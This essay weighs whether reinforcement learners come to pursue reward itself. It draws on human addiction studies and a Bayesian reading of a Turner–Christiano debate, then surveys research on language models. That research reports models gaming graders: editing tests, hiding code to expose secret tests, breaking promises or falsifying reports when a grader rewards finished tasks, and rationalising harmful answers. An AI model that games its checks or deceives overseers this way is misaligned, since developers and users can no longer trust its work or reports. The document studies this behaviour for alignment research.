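The Vietnam War brought a much larger change of circumstances. By 1971 heroin was cheap, easy to find and pure enough to smoke around American bases there. Lee Robins, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and her team interviewed about 900 enlisted men 8 to 12 months after they went home that September. Nearly half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had been addicted.

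Of the men who had been addicted there, 5% became addicted again within ten months of returning and 12% within three years, mostly for a short while. Few had received treatment at home, and about half used the drug again at least once. The men had felt a strong artificial reward many times, had organised part of their lives around it and knew where to find it, but for most of them it did not remain a goal.

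Nearly everything changed at once for these men, so the study cannot show which change caused their recovery. Heroin at home was expensive and weak, and most users had to inject it. The men left the fear and boredom of the war and went back to families and jobs, away from the places and people they associated with the drug. The Army also tested their urine before departure and kept back those who failed until they were clean. They recovered much better than most addicted people who sought treatment in the United States, but many of those patients had started using earlier, in worse circumstances, and returned to the same surroundings after treatment.

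### Medicines for Parkinson's disease

Levodopa, the main treatment for Parkinson's disease, turns into dopamine in the brain and replaces some of what the lost neurons would have released. Dopamine agonists, another kind of medicine, activate dopamine receptors directly. Patients take these medicines to help them move, so their compulsions are less likely to come from whatever first draws people to illegal drugs.

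Roughly 3 to 4% of Parkinson's patients begin to take far more of their medicine than they need. They hoard tablets and resist any cut in the dose, even when the medicine causes violent involuntary movements. They come closer than anyone else in ordinary medicine to pursuing dopamine itself, since the tablets do little more than help the brain make it. But many also dread the stiffness and low mood that return as a dose wears off, so they may be seeking relief.

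A larger group develops a compulsion for something else. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 13.6% of 3,090 patients had at least one such problem. Compulsive shopping affected 5.7%, gambling 5.0%, binge eating 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5%. The rate was 17.1% among patients taking an agonist and 6.9% among the others. That comparison alone does not prove that the medicine was responsible, but the behaviour often fades when doctors reduce the dose, and agonists have had the same effect on people who took them for restless legs.

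Prediction errors offer one explanation. Dopamine falls when a bet loses, and a medicine that keeps the receptors active may hide the fall. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones when on their medicine, and the reverse when off it.

Suppose a slot machine player wins 10 units one time in five and loses 5 units otherwise. The average result is −2, so a learner who weighs gains and losses equally will come to value the machine at −2 and stop playing. If the medicine reduces the effect of negative errors to a quarter, the value settles where 0.2 × (10 − V) = 0.8 × ¼ × (V + 5), which gives V = 2.5. The patient now finds a losing machine attractive, even if neither the machine nor the patient's memory of the losses has changed.

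Timing may explain why patients taking a dopamine agonist become drawn to slot machines rather than to the tablets. An agonist acts for many hours, so there is no sudden reward soon after swallowing it, and the drug instead reinforces whatever the patient is doing later. Compulsive use of the medicine is more closely associated with levodopa and other faster-acting treatments. A change in the signal therefore need not make a person want the signal, and more often it has made patients want things that were already within reach. Some of the gamblers may want the excitement rather than the winnings, but that is also different from wanting dopamine.

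### What users seek

Cigarettes make it unusually easy to separate a drug from the things that normally come with it. In a 2010 study by Jed Rose and colleagues, smokers could choose between puffs of smoke with almost no nicotine and nicotine infused straight into a vein, and they preferred the smoke. Nicotine had presumably made smoking attractive at first, but by then these smokers wanted the taste, the smell and the feeling in the throat even without the drug. We would expect this if credit goes to cues that come before the signal.

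A pleasant feeling is not always the goal either. In a 1991 experiment by Richard Lamb and colleagues, five men with a history of opioid use could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes. They worked for a low dose of morphine but not for a placebo, even though they reported no more effect from the morphine than from the placebo. This is good evidence that reinforcement can occur without felt pleasure, but poor evidence that the men wanted the dopamine signal, because they could not have reported getting it.

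Rats also take much less cocaine than they could. If each press brings a larger dose, they press less often. Models in which the animal tries to hold the drug at a certain level predict the timing of these presses well. Redish thinks such models may describe animals that are not addicted, and that a minority lose this control.

Relief becomes a more important motive with long use. According to an old theory that Redish reviews, the brain responds to each dose with an opposite reaction, which grows stronger over time and outlasts the pleasure. A heroin user in this state takes the drug to stop feeling sick. Many people also start using drugs for relief. At the launch of the UN's latest report, research chief Chloé Carpentier said that men mostly start for sensation or because of their peers, while women more often start to treat pain or mental health problems (United Nations, 2026, transcript).

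Some drug use may have no goal when it occurs. *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a study in which 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 others learned actions that earned points that counted towards money. After long training, the researchers made some of the outcomes worthless, and the cocaine users were more likely than the others to keep responding for them. In *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, Keramati and Gutkin (2012) start from a related observation, that addicted people work for drugs they rate as worth little. In their model, the drug inflates the values behind low-level habits but leaves the person's considered judgement largely unchanged.

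Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because people who need money for drugs often find it in new and elaborate ways. Redish gives the example of someone who robs a shop to pay for a dose, which takes planning. Craving is also for something specific, usually a particular drug taken in a particular way. Holton and Berridge (2014) argue in *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion* that craving leaves some room for choice. People cannot directly control their dopamine system, just as they cannot directly control what they see, but in both cases they can still decide how to respond.

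This evidence suggests that most addicted people want some mixture of a drug, the way it makes them feel, and relief from being without it, in proportions that vary from person to person. Few if any want dopamine itself. This supports the third premise as worded more than it supports the premise's broader point, because a person who gives up a family for heroin is pursuing something much closer to the signal than friends or food are.

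How far this goes depends heavily on how fast the drug acts. Nora Volkow's brain scans showed that an ordinary oral dose of methylphenidate, a medicine for attention deficit disorder, blocks more than half of the brain's dopamine pumps, much as a pleasurable dose of cocaine does. The drug takes about an hour to peak when swallowed and seldom produces a high, but it acts within minutes when injected and often does produce one. The amount of dopamine activity matters less than whether it rises suddenly and soon after something the person did.

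People can also choose a quick reward despite later harm because they give less weight to delayed outcomes. Redish uses a common formula for the value of a delayed reward, V = r/(1 + kd), where r is the reward's immediate value, d is the delay and k measures impatience. For example, a cigarette might be worth 10 and a health benefit that comes ten days later worth 30, with k at 0.5 per day. Twenty days before the cigarette is available, it is worth 0.9 and the benefit 1.9, so the smoker sincerely plans to quit. When the cigarette is in hand, it is worth 10 and the benefit only 5. The formula produces this reversal without assuming that the smoker wants the dopamine signal itself. Addicted people tend to discount the future especially steeply, which would make such reversals more frequent.

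Nobody becomes dependent on a drug without taking it, but the Vietnam study and the survey figures show that taking it is far from enough. Larger doses and longer use raise the risk, more clearly for heroin than for cocaine. What else a person has to live for seems to matter at least as much. The men who came home from Vietnam had work and families waiting, Venniro's rats had a companion behind the door, and the UN's report links the harms of drug use to poverty, homelessness and poor mental health. A learner is most likely to make a strong, fast reward its main goal when it has experienced that reward and has little else worth wanting.

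## How much the human case should change our expectations

The evidence from surveys, electrodes and drugs suggests that most people mainly want things in the world, at least when no strong, fast artificial reward is easily available. The implications for AI systems depend on the fourth premise of the argument from the human case, that people resemble such systems in the respects that matter. A partial resemblance can still be informative, as it is when doctors use mice to learn how a drug might affect people. In the comments under Ngo's post, Turner and Christiano tried to quantify how much we can learn about machines from people.

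### The size of the update

Turner argued that people's interest in the world is more likely if reinforcement tends to produce such interests than if it does not. Christiano agreed that this was evidence but thought it extremely weak. Over millions of generations, evolution selected animals that were good at pursuing external goals, so he would expect animals to have such goals whatever reinforcement does by itself.

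Bayes's rule turns this disagreement into arithmetic. Suppose reinforcement learners either usually come to care mainly about reward (the reward hypothesis) or usually come to care mainly about other things (the world hypothesis). The observation is that people care about many things in the world. Then:

new odds on the world hypothesis = old odds × P(observation, if world hypothesis) / P(observation, if reward hypothesis)

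The likelihood ratio is the chance that people would care about the world if the world hypothesis were true, divided by the chance that they would if the reward hypothesis were true. Christiano thinks people would probably care about the world even under the reward hypothesis. If that chance is 0.8, the ratio is at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, because no probability exceeds 1. Someone who began at even odds would move to 1.25 to 1 in favor of the world hypothesis, or about 56%. Turner put the chance under the reward hypothesis at about 0.2. He gave no figure for the world hypothesis, but if that chance is 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and the same person would move to about 82%.

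| Chance of the observation if learners usually seek reward | Chance if they usually seek other things | Ratio | Belief in the world hypothesis, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 56% | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.13 | 53% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 64% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 82% | 53% |

Christiano's comment gives the cap of 1.25 but attaches the 80% to the wrong hypothesis. He wrote it as the chance that people care about the world if reinforcement learners *don't* usually care about reward. With 0.8 in that position, the evidence for the world hypothesis isn't capped at 1.25. It is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if the chance under the reward hypothesis is 0.2, and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 if that chance is 0.1. The slip seems to come from writing the ratio upside down, with the reward hypothesis on top. That ratio can't exceed 1.25, but it measures evidence for reward-seeking.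 Just before this, he had called the chance "fairly high" on the reward hypothesis, so he clearly meant the 80% to apply there, which gives a cap of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

He thinks the true ratio is even smaller. It shrinks further for conclusions about neural networks, because "reinforcement learning" covers many loosely related methods and brains differ from networks in many other ways. Overall, the human case changes his odds by less than 10%, which would take someone from 50% to about 52%.

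These calculations also assume that the observation is certain, although the third premise is only plausible. With Turner's 0.2 and a 0.9 chance of the observation if the world hypothesis is true, learning that people care mainly about reward would lower the probability of the world hypothesis from 50% to 11%. Someone who is 80% sure that most people care mainly about the world should therefore give the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 11%, or about 68%.

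### Where human desires come from

If most human desires come from something other than reinforcement, people would care about the world on either hypothesis, and the ratio would be close to 1. Christiano raised this objection in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*. He doubts that reinforcement explains the details of why parents want their children to succeed, or why people fear death. Evolution selected human minds for fitness, and he sees no reason why the best design for fitness would use reinforcement alone. He also thinks most psychologists would find such an account of people eccentric.

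Byrnes replied that the program for an artificial reinforcement learner also contains much besides reinforcement. It may have a model of the world that learns by prediction, code that calculates the reward, initial settings for the network, and routines that move information in memory. Engineers still call the whole program a reinforcement learner. His account of the brain similarly includes circuits that the genome specifies in detail, such as one that regulates the heartbeat, because a baby who had to learn to do that would die. He calls the account a conjecture and expects the psychologist Steven Pinker, for one, to object strongly.

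The circuit that controls heartbeat doesn't give people goals, and a model of the world mostly supplies things to want rather than the desire for them. Christiano's objection therefore depends on some part of the brain creating desires without reinforcement. Even fear of death could be learned through reinforcement, though nobody survives dying to learn from it. A child can learn to fear falls and deep water from pain and from frightened parents, and may extend that fear to death after learning that falls and deep water can kill.

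A parent's hopes for a child who lives far away are harder to explain by reinforcement, because nothing the child does there reaches the parent's senses. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes a built-in "sympathy reward" that occurs when someone sees that a friend is happy, and also when they merely believe it. He compares this to the way a big spider is bad for an animal's prospects both when it is in plain view and when the animal has reason to think it is nearby. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view. Detecting the belief that one is nearby is more difficult, because the belief is in a part of the brain that learns, and genes can't specify in advance how that part will represent it. If Byrnes is right that the brain solves this problem, good news about a distant daughter can reinforce a father's concern for her, and his wish for her success could come from reinforcement.

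This reply helps Turner less than it seems to, because it keeps reinforcement at the centre of human desire only by adding a sympathy reward, which is very specific and had to evolve. A machine without that reward might learn in the same way and end up caring about nobody.

Christiano also asked what people's indifference to the wiring of their reward centres would correspond to in a machine. He suggested that an AI system might care not about the reward used in the training update but about the number someone enters in the dataset, or something even earlier in the chain, as long as that matched reward closely throughout training. A system that wanted a high number in the dataset would be as indifferent to the mathematics of training as people are to dopamine, but it would still be close to what the selection argument predicts.

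He even suspects that the human evidence points the other way. People seem to him to care about reward more than he would have guessed from the limited reinforcement in a lifetime. He suspects that other systems in the brain account for much of our conscious attitude to pleasure. Someone who eats three meals a day for 80 years eats about 88,000 meals. If a developer grades several million answers in one training run, the human case shows only the effects of a fairly small amount of reinforcement by comparison.

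### How evolution may have shaped reward

Even if people learn most of their desires by reinforcement, evolution shaped the kind of reinforcement. Christiano argues that evolution can be selective about this and add many other mechanisms. People whose brains learned to pursue their own reward signal at the expense of food and children would leave few descendants, so selection would favour brains that avoided the problem.

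There is some reason to think evolution put a lot of detail into the reward system. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, divides the brain into a part that starts out random and learns, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a "steering" part whose logic the genome specifies. Byrnes places the innate drives in the steering part, including the rewards for eating when hungry and escaping pain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* similarly proposes that evolution built many highly specific training signals to teach different parts of the cortex what an animal needs for its particular way of life. The cortex and cerebellum hold most of the brain's neurons, but the variety of cell types is greatest in deeper structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. We would expect this pattern if evolution had specified the drives in detail and left the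 cortex to learn.

Gwern describes a more general version of this idea in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. A fast learner guided by an approximate signal can go badly wrong, but a slow test against reality, such as death or failure to reproduce, limits how wrong it can go. On this view, people's rewards track useful things fairly well because lineages whose rewards tracked them badly died out. A machine's reward has no such history unless its developers create one by discarding designs that fail.

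Turner answers that selection against reward-seeking may have been weak. He imagines an ancestor who cared only about rewarding feelings, such as those from eating bread, having sex, watching a son's birth and gaining power in the tribe. In the ancestor's environment, the surest way to get those feelings was to do those things. This person would therefore have eaten, mated, looked after the son and sought allies, much like a neighbour who valued bread and sons for themselves. Selection acts on what animals do, so it would not have strongly favoured either of them.

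Turner considers two ways in which the ancestor might still have done worse. First, someone who wants feelings may find a shortcut to them, such as masturbation, and neglect activities that produce children. But many people masturbate, and evolution has not removed the habit, although it looks like an obvious target. Second, other people might notice that the ancestor was only using them. Turner replies that someone who enjoys their friends' company and success has good reason to treat them well, so there would be little bad behaviour to detect. He adds that evolution can only build on what it already has, and may not have had an easy route away from reward-seeking. He bases his estimate of 0.2 on these arguments.

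Vivek Hebbar, another commenter, asked whether such an ancestor would die for their children when doing so would help their genes survive. The obvious answer is no, because the ancestor would get no more rewarding feelings after death. Turner agreed that this was a good counterpoint. He could think of explanations, such as the ancestor having learned to seek status, which sacrifice brings, but he found them contorted. He suggested that the example was perhaps one bit of evidence against his view, which would halve the odds on it.

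The human case changes the final figure modestly. Suppose that, on the reward hypothesis, the chance that people care about the world is 0.2 if evolution was indifferent to reward-seeking and 0.8 if evolution selected against it. Someone who thought indifference three times as likely as selection against it would put the overall chance at 0.35. Halving those odds raises it to 0.44. If the chance that people care about the world is 0.9 on the world hypothesis, the likelihood ratio favoring that hypothesis falls from about 2.6 to 2.0. Starting from even odds, belief in the world hypothesis then falls from 72% to 67%.

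Some rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode, even though their ancestors had learned by reinforcement for a very long time. If evolution protected these rats against wireheading, the protection came in good part from keeping the reward signal inside the skull, where no animal could reach it, and much less from making them indifferent to it. Their ancestors had no electrodes, so there was no selection against using them. Developers can similarly keep the reward out of a system's reach, but this protection fails if the system can find and edit the relevant files.

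### Whether other animals add evidence

Turner mentioned that many animals learn by reinforcement, which might seem to strengthen the evidence. If each species were an independent test with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, ten species would give a combined ratio of 1.25^10, or about 9.3, which would raise belief from 50% to 90%.

Monkeys, rats and people are not separate tests, because they inherited dopamine neurons and much of the surrounding circuitry from common ancestors. Evolution also selected all of them for pursuing things in the world, which Christiano considers the decisive influence. If that selection explains why people want food and company, it also explains why monkeys do, and a tenth species would add almost no evidence to the first. A distant relative with a very different brain would be a better test of whether the wiring matters, but it would have undergone the same kind of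 selection.

It is also harder to tell what an animal wants than what a person wants. We cannot ask a monkey whether it would plug into Nozick's experience machine, and the electrode and drug experiments gave mixed results.

Animals may support a different argument, which Christiano mentioned but set aside because he thought Turner was not making it. If reinforcement reliably produced creatures that cared only about their reward signals, natural selection would have tended to work against it, yet a great many species learn by reinforcement. Christiano thinks this justifies only a small update, because it is easy to build a brain that uses reinforcement as one part of a more complicated system and ends up with many goals other than reward. The spread of reinforcement across species shows that it can work in evolved brains, but not that it would work without the rest of such a system.

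### The parallel with genetic fitness

Turner's essay also uses evolution as a case in which selection for descendants did not make people want descendants above all else. Christiano thought this was a much stronger argument for Turner's position than the one from human learning, so he responded to it first.

*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* points out that people regularly trade genetic fitness off against other things they value. Many couples who could raise six children choose to have one or none. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagines a human engineer who has just invented a creature that can plan. The engineer would give it fitness as an explicit goal, and the creature would work out that fatty food and sex usually help, but it would not invent condoms. Evolution doesn't plan ahead, so it left people with a collection of separate appetites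 that had served fitness in the past.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues instead that evolution succeeded by its own standard, because intelligence enormously increased the human population. If intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or early relatives of elephants, but there are none. This is a fair point about results and a reason not to treat human evolution as a plain failure, but Turner's argument is about motives. People who want sex, food and thriving children can multiply without wanting fitness, just as a language model can earn high reward without wanting reward.

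A stronger reply is Christiano's objection that our ancestors knew nothing about genes, whereas an AI system will understand reward during training. But our ancestors did know what grandchildren were, and wanting as many as possible would have served fitness far better than the motives people actually have, a mixture of comfort, curiosity, rivalry and affection. Ignorance of genetics therefore can't be the whole reason that evolution didn't make people pursue descendants single-mindedly.

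*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* offers a different argument against the claim that the missing concept settles the matter. Evolution gave people a desire for status, which survives in cultures very unlike those of our ancestors. Status is abstract, and its outward signs differ greatly between a monastery and a stock exchange. If evolution could make people want it, then abstractness alone does not prevent reward from becoming a goal, although Ngo's argument about hard-to-learn goals might suggest that it does.

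The fitness parallel refutes the simple rule that selecting agents for X always produces agents that want X. It gives us little evidence about how often the rule fails in AI training, because natural selection and training work so differently.

### Why Byrnes prefers learning within a lifetime

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can build up knowledge of almost any subject, is unlikely to come from an automatic search that designs an intelligent mind from scratch. The comparison to evolution assumes such a search, with programmers who watch it without understanding what is happening. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding thousands of random machines. People also designed every well-known learning algorithm, including temporal-difference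 learning. Automatic search suits algorithms that are complicated but take little computation to run, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms are fairly simple but take a lot of computation to run, so searching through millions of them would be wasteful.

He prefers to compare the genome with a program's source code. The genome contains instructions for building a learner, like the code for training a system to play Pac-Man. Evolution produced the genome, as engineers write the code. A lifetime of learning corresponds to the training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained player. In a discussion of *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he adds that human learning needs only modest computing power and takes place in the real world, whereas evolution needed a vast number of lives.

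Comparing training to evolution rather than to a lifetime of learning can reverse a prediction. Suppose an agent likes raspberries and knows that training would reward it more for picking blueberries. If training resembles evolution, and keeps or discards whole agents by their score, the agent should pick blueberries so that it survives and keeps its love of raspberries. If training resembles a lifetime, and each reward changes what the agent likes, it should avoid blueberries for the same reason that people avoid heroin. Byrnes attributes the difference to the learning algorithm. He associates the first prediction with model-free training that updates at the end of each episode, and the second with agents that plan using a model of the world and learn as they go. Common methods for training language models update only after an answer is finished, so in this respect they are closer to evolution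 than the source-code comparison suggests.

Christiano's objection also changes when engineers, rather than evolution, design the rewards. If evolution produced rewards and circuits that kept people from wireheading, engineers could in principle do the same. But evolution had millions of generations for failures to be eliminated, while engineers may have only a few attempts to get a powerful system right. Byrnes expects them to start with whatever reward function is easy and obvious, and to proceed by trial and error.

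He prefers this comparison, but he isn't an optimist. In July 2026 he warned in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* that systems that choose their actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend to be ruthless and callous, if they worked at all. He excludes today's language models, which he thinks get most of their ability from imitating people. A system can ignore its reward signal and still have terrible goals, so the human case could perfectly predict whether AI systems will wirehead and still offer no reassurance about what else they might do.

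### Why one case supports "need not" better than "usually will not"

Only one of Christiano's two objections weakens the modest conclusion that the signal need not become the goal. If evolution shaped people's rewards so that they would not seek the signal, people are still reinforcement learners who don't seek it, so the modest conclusion holds. But if human desires mostly came from somewhere other than reinforcement, they would be poor evidence about the goals reinforcement produces, and even the modest conclusion would lose much of its support.

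Suppose the rival to the modest conclusion is that reinforcement always makes the signal a learner's main goal. Someone who is 99% sure that reinforcement formed most human desires must assign the observation a probability of only about 0.01 if the rival view is true. If the probability is 0.9 under the modest conclusion, the likelihood ratio is 90, and belief in the modest conclusion rises from 50% to 99%. For someone who is only 80% sure about reinforcement, the ratio is 4.5 and belief rises to 82%. A single case can therefore nearly settle the question, but only for someone who is almost certain that reinforcement formed most human desires.

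Suppose we know nothing about what share of reinforcement learners end up wanting mainly things other than reward, and treat every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If people were a randomly chosen example, observing that they mainly want other things would raise the chance that the share is above half from 50% to 75%. The chance that it is above nine-tenths would rise only from 10% to 19%. Ten independent examples with the same result would raise that last chance to about 69%.

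People are not a randomly chosen example, though, and monkeys and rats are not independent examples, because the same process of natural selection produced them all, with rewards that suited their ways of life. The most informative further examples would be reinforcement learners that evolution did not shape, with rewards that engineers chose for some other purpose.

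## What language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue

Engineers chose the rewards used to train language models, which evolution did not shape. Researchers can also copy a model, change one thing about the copy and compare it with the original, which nobody can do with a person. Models don't start reinforcement learning from nothing, though, because they have already learned to predict human text during pretraining.

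### What a model knows before reinforcement begins

Language models learn about reward functions, test scores and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025, Turner therefore withdrew part of the 2022 argument as it applied to these models, adding that only evidence could settle what happens. Blocking may also favour reward in this case.

Knowing about reward is different from wanting it, as Byrnes's indifference to cocaine shows. Most pretraining text also describes people who pursue love, money, knowledge or revenge, so a model learns the idea of reward along with many other goals it could imitate.

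Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that the hidden tests probably check for a certain format, and its answer scores well, training makes it more likely to write that sentence again, along with the rest of its output. Højmark and colleagues gave two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 (copies saved at different points in training) tasks designed to bring out such reasoning. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so they took some of these actions without writing about the grader.

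A model may also train on thousands of kinds of task that share little except a grader. A toy model of reinforcement shows why this could matter. It sorts each attempt at a task into one of two kinds, depending on whether the learner reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to the task:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the learner reasons about reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it does not. Both averages lie between 0 and 1. If training follows the slope of expected reward, the push on p is p(1 − p)(S − L) and the push on local skill is (1 − p)L(1 − L). (Strictly, these are pushes on the log-odds of p and L.)

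If the learner reasons about reward in 1% of attempts (p = 0.01), earning 0.7 when it does and 0.3 otherwise, the push on p is about 0.004. The push on local skill is about 0.21, some 50 times as strong. With a single kind of task, local skill will probably improve enough to remove the advantage of reasoning about reward before that reasoning becomes common. But if there are 100 kinds of task, and reasoning about reward carries over fully between them while local skills do not carry over at all, the pushes on p add up to about 0.4. This is nearly twice the push on any one local skill, so reward-seeking can become common before local skills remove its advantage. This requires more kinds of task if the reasoning is rarer at the start.

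Nobody has fitted this toy model to a real training run, and its assumptions favor reward-seeking. A learner that can predict exactly what the grader will reward still has to write a working program, so its success may depend on the same local skills. Abilities such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks without involving reward.

The toy model suggests why people and language models might differ. Thinking about dopamine does not help anyone choose a better restaurant, so S is no higher than L for people, and reinforcement does not favour the thought. A language model, however, can find it helpful to think about a grader when predicting its score. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of this on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in which researchers weakened the model's internal representation of the grader during training. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

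### Training on a described character

Other features of AI training could keep reward from becoming the goal. Developers often train a model on a written description of how it should behave, sometimes called a constitution, and the goals this creates might persist even when reinforcement learning rewards something else.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained it to follow a constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They first used invented documents about the rules, then example answers that followed them, and then reinforcement learning in which another AI model judged whether answers complied. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

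In one experiment, models earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Without character training, the rate of seriously harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Models with character training reached 60% in the same time and had caught up by step 120. When some of the other prompts still earned reward for following the constitution, the rate reached 65% by step 120. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other models with character training, so the rule doesn't explain the delay.

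Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued in their reasoning that their rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The model without character training did this before 34% of its harmful answers. The character-trained models reinterpreted their goals to fit the reward, whereas Turner expects an intelligent agent to protect its goals by avoiding rewards that would change them.

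The models also had less opportunity to avoid the reward than people do. Someone who fears addiction can stay away from cocaine, but a model can't choose its training tasks. If it gives the rewarded answer even occasionally, training can reinforce that answer.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat on the tests. On a separate set of tasks that no honest program could pass, the model without character training increased its rate of cheating from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on these tasks. But on short written tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the other model. Their trained character seems to have lasted better where reinforcement had not directly opposed it.

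These results come from one small model and deliberately artificial rewards. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. The effects of training on such documents sometimes persist through later reinforcement learning and sometimes disappear when developers train the model to reason.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Neither experiment shows that the models wanted reward, since reinforcement can strengthen cheating in a model that never thinks about its score. Højmark and colleagues looked for the motive more directly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model thinks about its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that seeks reward in this sense should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader change.

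They worked with harmless matters of programming style. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with an explicit loop or with a one-line "comprehension", and either usually does the job. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred comprehensions and users preferred loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured:

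gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them − share when users want them

If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users' preferences over the grader's, and zero for one that ignored both.

About 4,600 documents described each invented preference. They covered what the grader or users wanted but never how AI systems responded, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, a model said it would side with users because graders would reward that.

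The method needs two conflicting preferences because a model may infer one party's preference from another's. In an early version with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions. Similarly, a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

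To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a larger open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well, so the training may be at fault rather than the method.

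### The o3 checkpoints

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from the o3 training run without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law on three matters of style, across 14 sets of programming tasks. Over the run, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over each of the others. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

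The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on longer programming exercises. Later checkpoints might have remembered the documents better, or had more chance to recall them because they reasoned for longer. The researchers examined these and other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the trend. Memory could still affect individual answers. In one transcript, a late checkpoint recalled that the grader preferred single quotation marks but not that the leadership preferred double ones, so it may not have noticed any conflict.

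In another experiment, the conflict was over honesty. To get access to a system, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, while the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
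|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finished tasks multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise by about 68, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. The same pattern appeared when the checkpoints decided whether to falsify a report to regulators.

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so they did not cause most of its dishonesty. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it mostly kept the promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it thought the grader would reward. This gives some hope for training, since a model like this will behave well as long as it expects a grader to reward good behaviour.

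The results are limited because they come from a single training run and from checkpoints without the safety training developers normally add before release. Most of the tasks were also short. The comparison is relative, so an untested influence, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models, might outweigh the grader.

### Reward hackers

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the intended work. Højmark and colleagues studied two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. They measured how often the models used comprehensions on short Python tasks, and averaged the difference in that rate over the grader's conflicts with users, with leadership and with European law.

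| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

These models had learned to edit test files, but the documents were about comprehensions and quotation marks. A narrow habit of editing tests would not make a model's coding style depend on the grader's preferences, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something more general about satisfying graders. Kimi K2.5's gap may have been smaller partly because the documents described OpenAI's grader and Kimi K2.5 comes from a different company.

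In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov also trained these two models on varied programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models then cheated on new tasks that were structured differently, and both sought reward more than they had before training. The trained gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The training did not make the models broadly malicious.

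More recent and more widely used systems show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, because a model can think about a grader and still do what the user wants.

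### Models that set their own grades

A separate grader normally determines a model's reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had models grade themselves. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of quality.

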